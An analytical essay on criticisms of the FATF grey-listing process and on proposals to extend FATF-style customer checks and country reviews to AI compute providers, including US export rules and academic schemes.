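Small and poor states say the process takes more resources than they can spare. AML Intelligence (2022), a trade publication, describes a cycle in which the officials who should be carrying out reforms often have to write the progress reports too. Suppose a finance ministry has six specialists in money laundering. If four of them spend two months preparing a report for the joint group, the ministry loses eight months of skilled work that could have gone into supervising banks.

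A country that misses most of its deadlines has to report more often, which adds to the burden on the countries that are furthest behind. More frequent reporting makes sense if the government is stalling, but if it has too few staff, the extra reports leave them even less time to work on the reforms.

The FATF replies that dirty money hurts the poorest countries most, by draining money from schools and hospitals, and that a listed country gets expert advice on where to concentrate its efforts. Both points are reasonable, and advice from experienced foreign officials could greatly help a small financial intelligence unit. But the action plan also commits the country to priorities that its government might not have chosen. Haiti's plan, for example, includes supervising the riskier non-financial businesses, identifying companies' owners and monitoring charities. The FATF (2026) acknowledges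 that Haiti is doing this "in the midst of the challenging social, economic and security situation".

The regional bodies that evaluate most of these countries are also under pressure, because they have small staffs and less time to finish their reports than in the previous round. Any delay or mistake affects the countries with the fewest people to contest it.

### Charities and families who depend on money from abroad

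Charities object both to the standard and to the way banks and governments use it. The FATF used to describe non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse. It dropped that wording in 2016 and revised the standard again in 2023. Governments are now supposed to identify the charities at real risk and leave the rest alone.

A government can also use the standard as an excuse. In December 2020, facing a possible grey listing, Turkey passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials who faced terrorism charges. Amnesty International accused the government of exploiting the FATF process to target its critics. The FATF had not asked for these powers, but it gave Turkey an internationally respectable reason to legislate on charities quickly. The FATF still listed Turkey in 2021.

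The FATF now puts warnings into the action plans themselves. In the plans for Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya and Lebanon, it tells the government to monitor charities according to risk and to avoid disrupting legitimate ones. Nepal's plan requires it to act against large illegal money-transfer dealers "without hindering financial inclusion". That is difficult in a country where money from workers abroad is worth about a quarter of GDP and many families receive it through such dealers.

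In its June 2026 list, the FATF also tells all countries to ensure that listings do not disrupt or discourage humanitarian aid, charity work or remittances. This is better than nothing, but it mostly addresses the wrong people, because banks decide which payments to block. A bank that blocks a harmless transfer to Yemen loses a small fee, while one that lets through a payment to an armed group could face a large fine. The FATF could make banks lose more from needless refusals only by persuading supervisors to penalise them, and few supervisors have shown any interest in doing so.

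How much harm the list does here is not well established. The fall of about 8 percent in customer payments to listed countries covers everything bank customers send, including remittances and payments for exports.

### Pakistan, Russia and political motives

Countries that dislike a listing often call it political, which is an easy accusation to make. Pakistan's case is more interesting because India, its main rival, said something similar.

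The FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018. According to press reports at the time, the United States and Britain had nominated it, with support from France and Germany, weeks after Washington suspended most of its security aid over Pakistan's handling of militant groups. In 2019 Pakistan asked the FATF to replace India as co-chair of the joint group reviewing its progress. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 actions in its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan with seven more. Pakistan's foreign minister asked whether the FATF was a technical body or a political one. A month later India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan's foreign ministry said his remark proved its point.

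Jaishankar's remark proves less than that, because he was talking to his own party and had good reason to claim credit. The outstanding action concerned the prosecution of senior figures in terrorist groups named by the UN, which is a central part of the standard. The second plan followed a 2019 evaluation by the Asia/Pacific regional body, which rated Pakistan low on 10 of the 11 outcomes, according to a 2022 report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Low ratings on six are enough for a referral, so Pakistan would very likely have come under review even if nobody had nominated it.

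Politics may well have determined when Pakistan was listed, and perhaps how long it stayed listed, but is much less likely to have determined whether it was listed at all. The FATF removed Pakistan in October 2022, after 52 months, and India did not prevent it. By then Pakistan had satisfactory ratings on 38 of the 40 Recommendations. Its ten low ratings for outcomes remained because assessors had not rated the outcomes again.

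The FATF's voting rules leave more room for politics at some stages than at others. When members can't agree on whether to list a country or remove it from the list, its status doesn't change. But if the country's joint group unanimously proposes removal, the Plenary can overturn the proposal only by consensus. A rival in the joint group can block that unanimity, so it is more dangerous than a rival elsewhere in the Plenary, which makes Pakistan's complaint about the co-chair easier to understand.

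Russia, by contrast, is on neither list, although many members would like to punish it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, without success.

Russia's 2019 evaluation was fairly good, and its ratings came nowhere near the thresholds for listing. Ukraine's case for listing Russia rests on later events, including Russia's arms trade with North Korea and its networks for evading sanctions. The procedures would allow this argument, because a delegation can nominate a country that appears to pose a substantial risk of financing weapons proliferation. But several large members, including China, India and Brazil, have not joined the sanctions on Russia, and any one of them could block a nomination by refusing to agree.

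Whether the failure to list Russia shows bias depends on what the list is for. If it is meant to warn banks about danger, leaving out a country that buys weapons from a blacklisted one looks odd. But listing Russia would achieve little if the aim is to make governments complete a programme of reforms, because President Putin will not change his war aims in response. A listing that most of the world saw as a wartime sanction could also make it harder to persuade other governments that the list is technical. Russia's suspension from the FATF already makes that harder, because it was based on the war rather than on Russia's controls against money laundering.

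Consensus also limits the United States, which can start a case and can usually find allies but can't finish one alone.

### Large financial centres and the Emirates

Another complaint, from campaigners and researchers in rich countries, is that the FATF is too lenient with places that handle large amounts of foreign money. When the FATF announced its 2024 criteria, Tom Keatinge of the think tank RUSI said they should come with higher standards for the international financial centres "that continue to facilitate global illicit flows" (RUSI, *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries*, 2024).

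Critics most often cite the United Arab Emirates. The FATF grey-listed it in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after finding that it had completed its action plan. Critics objected that Dubai was still a refuge for foreign criminals' money and a hub for evading sanctions on Russia. In April 2024 the European Parliament voted to stop the European Commission from taking the Emirates off the EU's own list, where it stayed until the summer of 2025. European banks therefore had to make enhanced checks on Emirati business for well over a year after the FATF delisted the country.

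The length of the Emirates' listing is not suspicious. It lasted just under 24 months, only a little less than usual, and Algeria's was shorter. A rich government can hire as many investigators and consultants as it needs, so it should be expected to finish early.

The critics have a point about what the FATF was measuring, because it removes a country from the list once the country has improved enough to meet its plan. The Emirates could open more cases, inspect more firms and complete the rest of its plan, and still attract more criminal money than Burkina Faso and Mali combined, because it has so many more banks, companies and luxury flats. A bank that takes removal to mean the country is now low-risk has misunderstood it, though the FATF encourages this mistake by announcing removals as good news.

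### The United States report of December 2026

The United States is the best test of equal treatment because it is the most influential member and its weaknesses are the most useful to criminals elsewhere. Anyone in the world can own an American company. Before the US evaluation was finished, Money Laundering Bulletin asked in *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* whether the country would ever be grey-listed.

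The FATF (2026) evaluated the United States jointly with its Asia/Pacific and Caribbean regional bodies, visiting in March and publishing the report on 1 December. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes the report's main findings. Pycraft writes critically about offshore finance, but he records the strengths along with the failures.

The report describes the American system as "mature and highly capable". It rates nine of the 11 outcomes high or substantial, compared with two for Belgium. It gives low ratings to the transparency of who owns companies and trusts, and to the supervision of non-financial businesses. The supervision rating is low because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies mostly have no comprehensive duties against money laundering. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports the same two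 weaknesses.

Neither is new. The 2016 column combines Pycraft's account with American Banker's *Here's What's Wrong with U.S. Anti-Laundering System, FATF Says*, and the 2024 column comes from FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

| | 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially or non-compliant | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Recommendation 24, on who owns companies | Non-compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
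| Outcome 5, ownership transparency in practice | Low | Not rated again | Low |
| Outcomes with weak ratings | 3 | Not rated again | 2 |

Ross Delston, a Washington lawyer, told American Banker in 2016 that the FATF had made many of the same criticisms ten years earlier, including the one about company ownership.

#### The rule exempting American companies

The legal rating went up and then down because the United States introduced a reporting duty and then largely abolished it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes both changes. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, overriding President Trump's veto, and from January 2024 tens of millions of companies had to tell FinCEN who owned them. In March 2025 the Treasury, under the second Trump administration, exempted domestic companies in an interim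 rule. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they can leave out American owners.

Randall (2026) says in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* that 99.9 percent of companies are now exempt. The FATF report compares an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year with the 32 million companies that the original rule was meant to cover. The ratio is rough because only the first figure is annual, but the exemption is clearly almost complete. FinCEN had already collected about 15 million reports from domestic companies and plans to delete them.

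FinCEN justifies the deletion on grounds of privacy, information security and public trust. The argument has merit, because a database of millions of owners is likely to attract hackers and most of the people in it run ordinary businesses. American banks must also still identify a company's owners when it opens an account, so the authorities have not lost the information completely. But a company that buys a house for cash and keeps its accounts abroad may never deal with an American bank. A rule that would have covered many such purchases is on hold after a Texas court decision, according to the FACT Coalition, a campaign group. In May the government's own auditor, GAO, told the Treasury to deal with the gaps left by the wider exemptions (*Corporate Transparency*, 2026).

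The assessors visited before the August rule, but the interim exemption had been in force for a year, so the ratings reflect most of the change. A footnote records the final rule and the planned deletion. The FATF wants the United States to remove the exemption for American owners and has given it three years to complete this and the other main actions.

#### Applying the thresholds

| Test for referral to the review group | United States | Met? |
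|---|---|---|
| 15 or more weak legal ratings | 10 | No |
| 3 or more weak ratings on the six core Recommendations | Not given by Pycraft | Probably not |
| 9 or more outcomes low or moderate, including 2 low | 2, both low | No |
| 6 or more outcomes low | 2 | No |

Only the second test is in doubt. The FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up with three years to act, while a country under review normally has to report after one, which suggests that the United States did not meet the test. The strengths identified in the report, such as financial intelligence, sanctions and the core of financial supervision, also overlap substantially with the six core Recommendations.

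Enhanced follow-up was unavoidable, since a single low outcome is enough to trigger it. Any other country with the same ratings would also have entered enhanced follow-up and stayed off the grey list, so the FATF seems to have applied its own rules equally. To its credit, it also gave its most powerful member the lowest possible rating on a subject where the government had just moved in the opposite direction. The US Treasury had presented the report's adoption in November as recognition of the American system's effectiveness.

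The case of the British Virgin Islands shows why people still object. The FATF grey-listed the territory in June 2025, although its legal ratings in 2024 were better than those of the United States in 2026. The territory, which has roughly 40,000 people, had weak ratings on every outcome, while the United States has very weak ratings on two.

The thresholds give each of the 11 outcomes equal weight in every country. This simplification is sensible for most countries and keeps politics out of the count, but the harm from a weak rating depends on the country's role in the world economy. The damage is mostly local when Papua New Guinea's authorities can't identify who owns its companies. But if American authorities have the same problem, a corrupt official in Papua New Guinea can put his money in an American company, and his own country's investigators may never find it. The United States would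 meet the third test only if seven more of its outcomes fell to moderate, which worse ownership rules alone could not cause.

#### Nomination and the deadline in 2029

A delegation could still nominate the United States. One ground is that a country "has seriously weakened its legal and regulatory framework" after its evaluation was adopted. The August rule fits this ground badly because it came two months before the adoption in October, though the deletion of the 15 million reports might fit better if it happens after the adoption. Another ground, a legal framework that breaks important parts of the standard, does not depend on timing. The nomination would fail, however, because it would need consensus and the United States has many allies among the delegations.

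It is also hard to see what listing the United States would do. Markets can enforce a listing when foreign banks are able to avoid the listed country. No large bank can avoid the dollar, and American authorities impose the fines that banks fear most.

The harder test comes in about October 2029, when the three years run out. The United States can satisfy the FATF on ownership only by reversing a rule it has just made permanent or by finding another way to get the same information to its investigators. If it does neither, it should face the same escalating measures as any other member, up to possible suspension. Whether the other members impose those measures will be better evidence of equal treatment than the ratings are.

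### What the FATF has changed

The FATF has three main answers to these complaints: the 2024 criteria, longer deadlines for the poorest countries, and seats for guests.

The criteria should help some poor countries. Least developed countries accounted for 12 of the 47 listings from 2018 to October 2024. The FATF hopes to halve the number of listings of low-capacity countries in general. If the criteria had been in force and had halved those 12, there would have been 41 listings, including the same three of FATF members. So the change would spare perhaps one country a year, which matters a great deal to that country but would leave the list much the same.

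They do very little about large financial centres. Members and high-income countries are now reviewed first, but only if they have met one of the referral tests, which the United States has not. Holding these centres to higher standards, as Keatinge suggests, would need a different kind of change. The FATF could, for example, refer any country with a low rating on ownership transparency if foreigners own a large number of its companies. That test would apply to the United States and probably several other members, so the members are unlikely to adopt it.

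The Guest Initiative invites a few non-members to FATF meetings to broaden regional perspectives. Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya as guests in October 2025, according to FATF (2025). All three have been grey-listed. Jamaica left the list in 2024 and Nigeria left in the week it first attended as a guest, while Kenya is still on it. Their officials can explain how a requirement works in a country with many cash businesses, and can see how the Plenary reaches its decisions.

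But there are only three guests for the 167 jurisdictions outside the membership, and a guest can't block a consensus. Non-members already attended through their regional bodies, so the initiative adds a voice but no power. Admitting more large developing countries as full members would do more. Indonesia joined in 2023, and Nigeria and Kenya would be obvious candidates once their systems are strong enough. But each new member would make consensus harder to reach and give one more government the ability to protect its allies.

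## Customer-check rules for compute providers and proposals to align them

The FATF wrote its standard ten years before it published its first list, so governments knew which rules they were expected to adopt. Compute providers have no common standard. China requires cloud firms to identify every customer, and the European Union puts its main AI duties on model developers. The United States has proposed broad customer checks but put only narrower ones into force. Researchers have argued since 2023 that countries should align these rules, and one group took the FATF as a model.

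### What countries would have to agree on

A compute provider's customer opens an account, pays for the hours of chip time it uses and runs its own software, which the provider normally doesn't inspect. A common standard would have to settle at least these points:

- which customers the provider must identify, and whether that includes the people who own them
- how much computing power a customer can rent before stricter checks begin
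- what the provider must record and report to the government
- when it must refuse a customer or cut one off
- who checks the customer when a reseller rents computing power in bulk and rents it out again

Governments want customer checks for two reasons. Some want to stop a rival country's companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy, which requires providers to find out where each customer is headquartered. Others want to know who is training powerful models, including at home, which requires providers to know how much computing power each customer uses and roughly what for. China could conceivably sign up to the second kind of rule, but it will not help enforce the first, which is aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

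### The American proposal of 2024

The most detailed draft of a general rule is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau was responding mainly to foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and then quickly move to others.

Under the proposal, every American cloud provider would collect each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, IP addresses, and means and source of payment. For a company, the provider would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too much work.

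Providers would have to verify only their foreign customers. They would collect the same details from Americans but generally wouldn't have to check those details, so a foreign customer who convincingly posed as an American might avoid verification. The bureau seems to have recognized this problem, since it asked the public whether the details would be enough to distinguish foreign customers from American ones.

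Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to make the same checks. But the foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not count as American providers, so a customer might avoid the rule by signing a contract with one of them.

Two other parts went beyond identity checks. A provider would report to the bureau any foreign customer's order that it knew could allow the customer to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could restrict or forbid accounts for customers from an entire country if a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for attacks or reselling them to attackers. This power is fairly close to an FATF countermeasure, except that one government would investigate and decide alone.

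The proposal has not become a general duty. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks.

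### Export controls on rented chips

The United States has gone further through export controls, though only recently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a third country.

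Since November 2023 the bureau has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement covers purchases through foreign branches because, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, it applies wherever the company itself is located. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the headquarters test to renting.

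According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to such companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

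A data centre that was already over the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat could work well against a firm that must keep buying American chips to stay in business, but it should work less well against one that already has enough for the next few years.

The rule gives data centres a strong reason to check who owns their customers, because "knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is very probable, and officials can infer it from a firm's deliberate failure to find out. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the bureau as requiring "robust due diligence" on customers, including any indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. But a data centre that has established that a customer has no such connection does not have to ask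 what the customer is training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how officials review applications to export certain chips to China. The final recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The United States does not generally require such checks from domestic data centres.

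All these rules work by controlling where the chips go, because current law doesn't clearly let the bureau control their rental. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau license remote access and punish violations, and the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators from both parties had introduced a companion bill the month before (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

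The Senate had still not voted on the bill by 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. The bill lets the bureau decide which chips, countries and customers to control. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, warns that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. If so, the law could fail to cover some providers.

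### The European Union, China and Malaysia

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates the firms that develop or use AI systems. A developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the level at which the Act presumes a "systemic risk". The Act does not require the cloud firm that rented out the chips to identify the developer or confirm the number of operations. Cloud providers in the EU must obey financial sanctions, so the larger ones check customers' names against sanctions lists, but this does little to catch a customer who gives a false name.

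*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) identified this as a general weakness of the first AI laws, which rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. A dishonest developer can avoid notifying the Commission with little risk of being caught if nobody else has a duty to report the same training run.

China has the broadest identity rule of these hosts. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires cloud providers to obtain a customer's real identity and to refuse service to anyone who won't give it. The duty covers domestic and foreign customers, however much computing power they use. Because the law is meant to stop fraud, it does not require providers to find out whether a customer is training a large model. A reviewer who checked only whether cloud firms must know their customers' names would have to rate China above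 the United States.

Malaysia has become a major host of data centres. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country. This addresses smuggling, but it does not cover customers abroad who rent chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre. The November 2026 rule puts some pressure on these rentals, because Malaysian data centres now need a US licence for new advanced chips unless an American company owns them.

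### How a refused customer can move

Suppose a new company registered in Singapore asks to rent 600 H100 chips from a provider in Virginia for 90 days. It says it is building a tool to find security flaws in software, but its director won't say who is paying. The provider has a policy of checking large customers and turns the company down.

The company then tries a provider in Malaysia, which accepts a registration certificate and payment in advance. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the order is worth $3.2 million, so the provider has a good reason to ask few questions. It also has no way of knowing about the refusal, because the first provider had no general duty to report it.

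None of the rules described above clearly prevents the rental. Malaysia's permit rule does not apply because the chips stay where they are. The 600 chips have a combined rating of about 9.5 million, below the American limit. Even if the hidden owner were a Chinese company, the order alone would not require a US licence, although it might if the data centre already rented many chips to other Chinese companies.

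Larger customers have moved in the same way. According to Freshfields, data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East built businesses on renting advanced chips to customers in places like China, where the chips could not be exported without a licence. This was generally legal. The new rule should stop the largest of these rentals if operators comply, but a customer who needs only a few hundred chips, or who comes from a country outside the rule, can still look for the provider with the fewest customer checks.

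Under a shared standard, the Malaysian provider would have to ask who was paying, and the Virginian provider would have to report a suspicious order to an agency that could warn its foreign counterparts. Banks already have both duties under the FATF Recommendations.

### Making compute providers check and report

The idea of extending these duties from banks to compute providers is older than the current American rules. Microsoft had already suggested know-your-customer checks for AI computing when *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out a full scheme for the United States.

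Egan and Heim would apply the checks only to customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. They measure this by the total number of operations, which a provider can estimate from its own bills:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If the company in the example achieves 40 percent of that speed, its 600 chips will perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The provider can calculate this without looking at the customer's code, which is why Egan and Heim think the scheme does not have to reduce customers' privacy much.

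Above the threshold, providers would verify the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to refuse a customer. Providers would also have to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise avoid the checks by staying below the threshold at each of several firms. The government would revise the threshold regularly, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

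Egan and Heim argued against banning Chinese customers from the cloud. They reasoned that the United States cannot take back an exported chip, while a provider can monitor how much a remote customer uses and cut off access at any time. A ban would also push Chinese companies towards their own chips or other countries' providers, and the United States would lose both the business and the ability to see what they were doing. The November 2026 rule follows this advice in part, since it sets a limit and allows licences above it. However, it gives the government a much less complete picture than Egan and Heim wanted, because it does not cover large customers from other countries.

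Their scheme concentrates on training and leaves the running of finished models for later work, a gap that is more serious today than it was in 2023. Someone who downloads a capable model and rents a few dozen chips to run it for cyberattacks will stay far below any threshold meant for training. A lower threshold would catch more of these customers, but it would also catch many universities and ordinary businesses.

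Heim and colleagues developed the idea the following year, in a paper that both Egan and Heim worked on. They point to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can deny boarding, and to the FATF's standards for banks as precedents for using private firms in this way. They give compute providers four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the models and data on its machines | Keeps thieves from copying a trained model |
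| Record keeper | Records who used how much computing power | Helps investigators trace a system after an incident |
| Verifier | Confirms identities and basic facts about the work | Checks whether a training run passed a reporting threshold |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends a customer's access | Refuses a developer who lacks a required licence |

Heim and colleagues think a compute provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and estimate the computing power used, from technical data it mostly has already. Without access to the customer's data and code, it cannot tell what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. "Confidential computing", in which the hardware helps a customer prove such facts without revealing the rest, might eventually solve this, but it needs more research. Even the simpler checks may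 get harder once customers have a reason to disguise one kind of work as another.

The proposed rules would extend the checks to domestic customers, which the 2024 proposal did not, and to companies that use their own data centres. Covering these companies is essential because several of the largest AI developers own their computing power or have close partnerships with the firms that do. Rules that applied only to outside customers would miss much of the most advanced work. But a company that checks itself is in a very different position from a bank that checks a stranger, so a government would need its own inspectors for these cases.

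### Certifying whole countries

Both papers call for international agreement but start with American rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) starts at the international level, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave each government to license and police its own firms. The proposal draws on the FATF and on the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping.

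Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI, and the organisation would review whether each country had the necessary laws and regulators. It would certify each country that passed, so it would not have to inspect every company. The standards could include customer checks by compute providers, although the proposal is about AI oversight in general.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, in which case each new member would make it more expensive for others to remain uncertified.

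Suppose Japan was certified and a neighbouring country was not. Firms in the neighbouring country could not sell car parts in Japan if they had designed them with a locally trained model, and the country might be unable to buy new chips. Its carmakers would then have a reason to press their government for better AI rules, much as Morse thinks bankers do after a grey-listing. The pressure would be more certain than under the FATF system because governments would impose it directly instead of leaving banks to decide how to react.

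The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used AI to design a brake pad. A strict ban would affect a large share of trade because so many firms now use AI for software and design, and a narrow ban would be easy to avoid. Affected governments would probably also challenge the ban under world trade rules. Restrictions on chips are more practical, because few companies make the most advanced ones and the United States already licenses their export. Egan and Heim mention a similar suggestion from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards.

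Certification also reverses the grey list's default, because a certifying body would begin with no approved countries. Its first members would therefore have to restrict trade with almost everyone or wait until enough other countries had passed.

### What governments have done with the idea

The United States briefly tried something similar on its own with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving the most advanced models and large clusters of chips to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. This resembles certification with a trade consequence, though no international body set the conditions or reviewed whether destinations met them.

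Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it (Morrison Foerster). The rule therefore gives almost no evidence of whether governments would have changed their laws to get more chips. It does show that even friendly governments object when one country unilaterally ranks them.

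Its replacement still singles out countries, requiring sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Commerce Secretary judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being passed on elsewhere. Four of the five are FATF members and help run the reviews they undergo there, but under the chip rules they can send comments to the bureau until 19 January 2027.

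When the bureau first asked for views in 2021, some respondents thought that capable attackers would get around identity checks. Others warned that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers based outside the United States. Criminals get around banks' checks too, using false documents and hired directors. That is a good reason not to expect too much from identity checks, but they would still make it slower and riskier to rent computing power under a false name.

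The second objection supports international rules more than it counts against checks. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks in the 2024 proposal as an important step, but urged the bureau to delay the monitoring of AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Heim and colleagues likewise thought their scheme would succeed only if several countries adopted it, because developers could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

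If American providers must report on their customers to the US government, foreign governments may not want to keep their work on those providers' machines. Heim and colleagues suggest that industry privacy standards could help, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to persuade enough countries to join.

If every government waits for its allies to act first, none will introduce customer checks for compute providers. The FATF's founders avoided this problem because most of the largest financial centres accepted the same standard at about the same time. To do the same for compute, the United States and a handful of other large host countries would need to introduce their checks together.

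## What a review-and-listing scheme for compute providers would need

Governments could adapt the FATF's standard, reviews and ratings for compute fairly easily. The list would be harder to adapt, because listing puts pressure on a country only if someone withholds something the country needs. Banks are supposed to do this after a grey-listing. For compute, the most plausible enforcers are the few governments that license exports of advanced chips. Relying on them would make the scheme more openly political than the FATF's.

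*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the FATF as one model for a body that would monitor how countries regulate AI and help them meet a common standard. Published proposals are far from a full design, so anyone adapting the FATF's system to compute providers has to infer most of the details from how the FATF works.

### The parts and their equivalents

| FATF part | Possible equivalent for compute | Main difficulty |
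|---|---|---|
| 40 Recommendations | About ten duties on customer checks, records, reports and supervision | Governments disagree about which customers are dangerous |
| Assessors from other countries | Lawyers, cloud engineers, and security and export-control officials | Most of the engineers work for the industry |
| Ratings of law | Whether the law imposes each duty | A government can pass a law and ignore it |
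| Ratings of results | Four or five measured outcomes | Nobody collects the data yet |
| Grey list and action plan | A public list of hosts with dated reforms | A warning alone may change little |
| Banks that react to the list | Chip suppliers bound by export law | A few governments control the supply |
| Technical help | Training and borrowed inspectors | Few people can do the training |

The standard would have to cover both providers' checks on customers and governments' supervision of providers. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider with close financial ties to an AI developer gains from the developer's rapid progress, so the two may collude on false reports. The researchers suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and a register of advanced chip sales. An inspector could compare the register with the number of chips a provider declares.

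Governments would also have to agree on who receives the reports. If a French company rents chips from an American provider, France may object to the provider reporting on the company to the US government. For close allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could report to the customer's government instead, perhaps on condition that the two governments share some information.

Assessors in a FATF-style review would judge whether the authorities supervise compute providers properly, so they would not need to look inside customers' models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international agreements depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. The reviews could start without these tools. But if a provider kept false records and its supervisor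 believed them, visiting assessors would probably believe them too.

The FATF took more than 20 years to start rating countries on results, and a compute scheme should do so from the beginning. Existing comparisons of AI governance rely more on published rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries' rules for AI agents into five tiers. The top two require some regulatory action, but a country can reach the middle tier with a policy arrangement alone. One indicator for cross-border enforcement is whether a country has signed a cooperation agreement, and the data come from public searches. Such searches can cover many countries with little effort, but they are unlikely to reveal that a regulator never visits a data centre.

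Some hosts would need help, although the industry could pay for part of it. At the $2.50 per chip per hour assumed in the earlier example, 100,000 fully rented chips bring in about $2.2 billion a year. A 0.1 percent levy on that revenue would raise about $2.2 million, enough for perhaps 15 inspectors and their equipment. Trained people would be harder to find than the money, so other members would have to lend staff at first.

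### Two invented hosts

Suppose two countries, Ardia and Belmora, each host about 100,000 advanced chips. Ardia's law imposes nine of the standard's ten duties, but its regulator has three staff and has never inspected a data centre. Belmora's law imposes only four, but its providers check customers carefully because their contracts with chip suppliers require it, and a telecoms regulator visits them twice a year.

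The grades below assume cut-offs at 40, 70 and 90 percent. For the first outcome, assessors place test orders under false identities, with the government's permission but without warning the providers.

| | Ardia | Belmora |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in law, out of 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Test orders that providers refused, out of 50 | 11 (22%): low | 41 (82%): substantial |
| Rented chip-hours that inspectors could trace to a verified customer | 48%: moderate | 93%: high |
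| Suspicious orders that authorities examined within 30 days | 2 of 40 (5%): low | 9 of 12 (75%): substantial |
| Foreign requests that authorities answered within 30 days | 3 of 20 (15%): low | 4 of 20 (20%): low |

A customer with something to hide would much rather rent in Ardia. But Belmora's weak law also causes some problems. Its regulator can't answer most foreign requests because the law bars it from sharing customers' details abroad. And if a provider found a less demanding chip supplier, it could drop most of its checks without breaking any rule.

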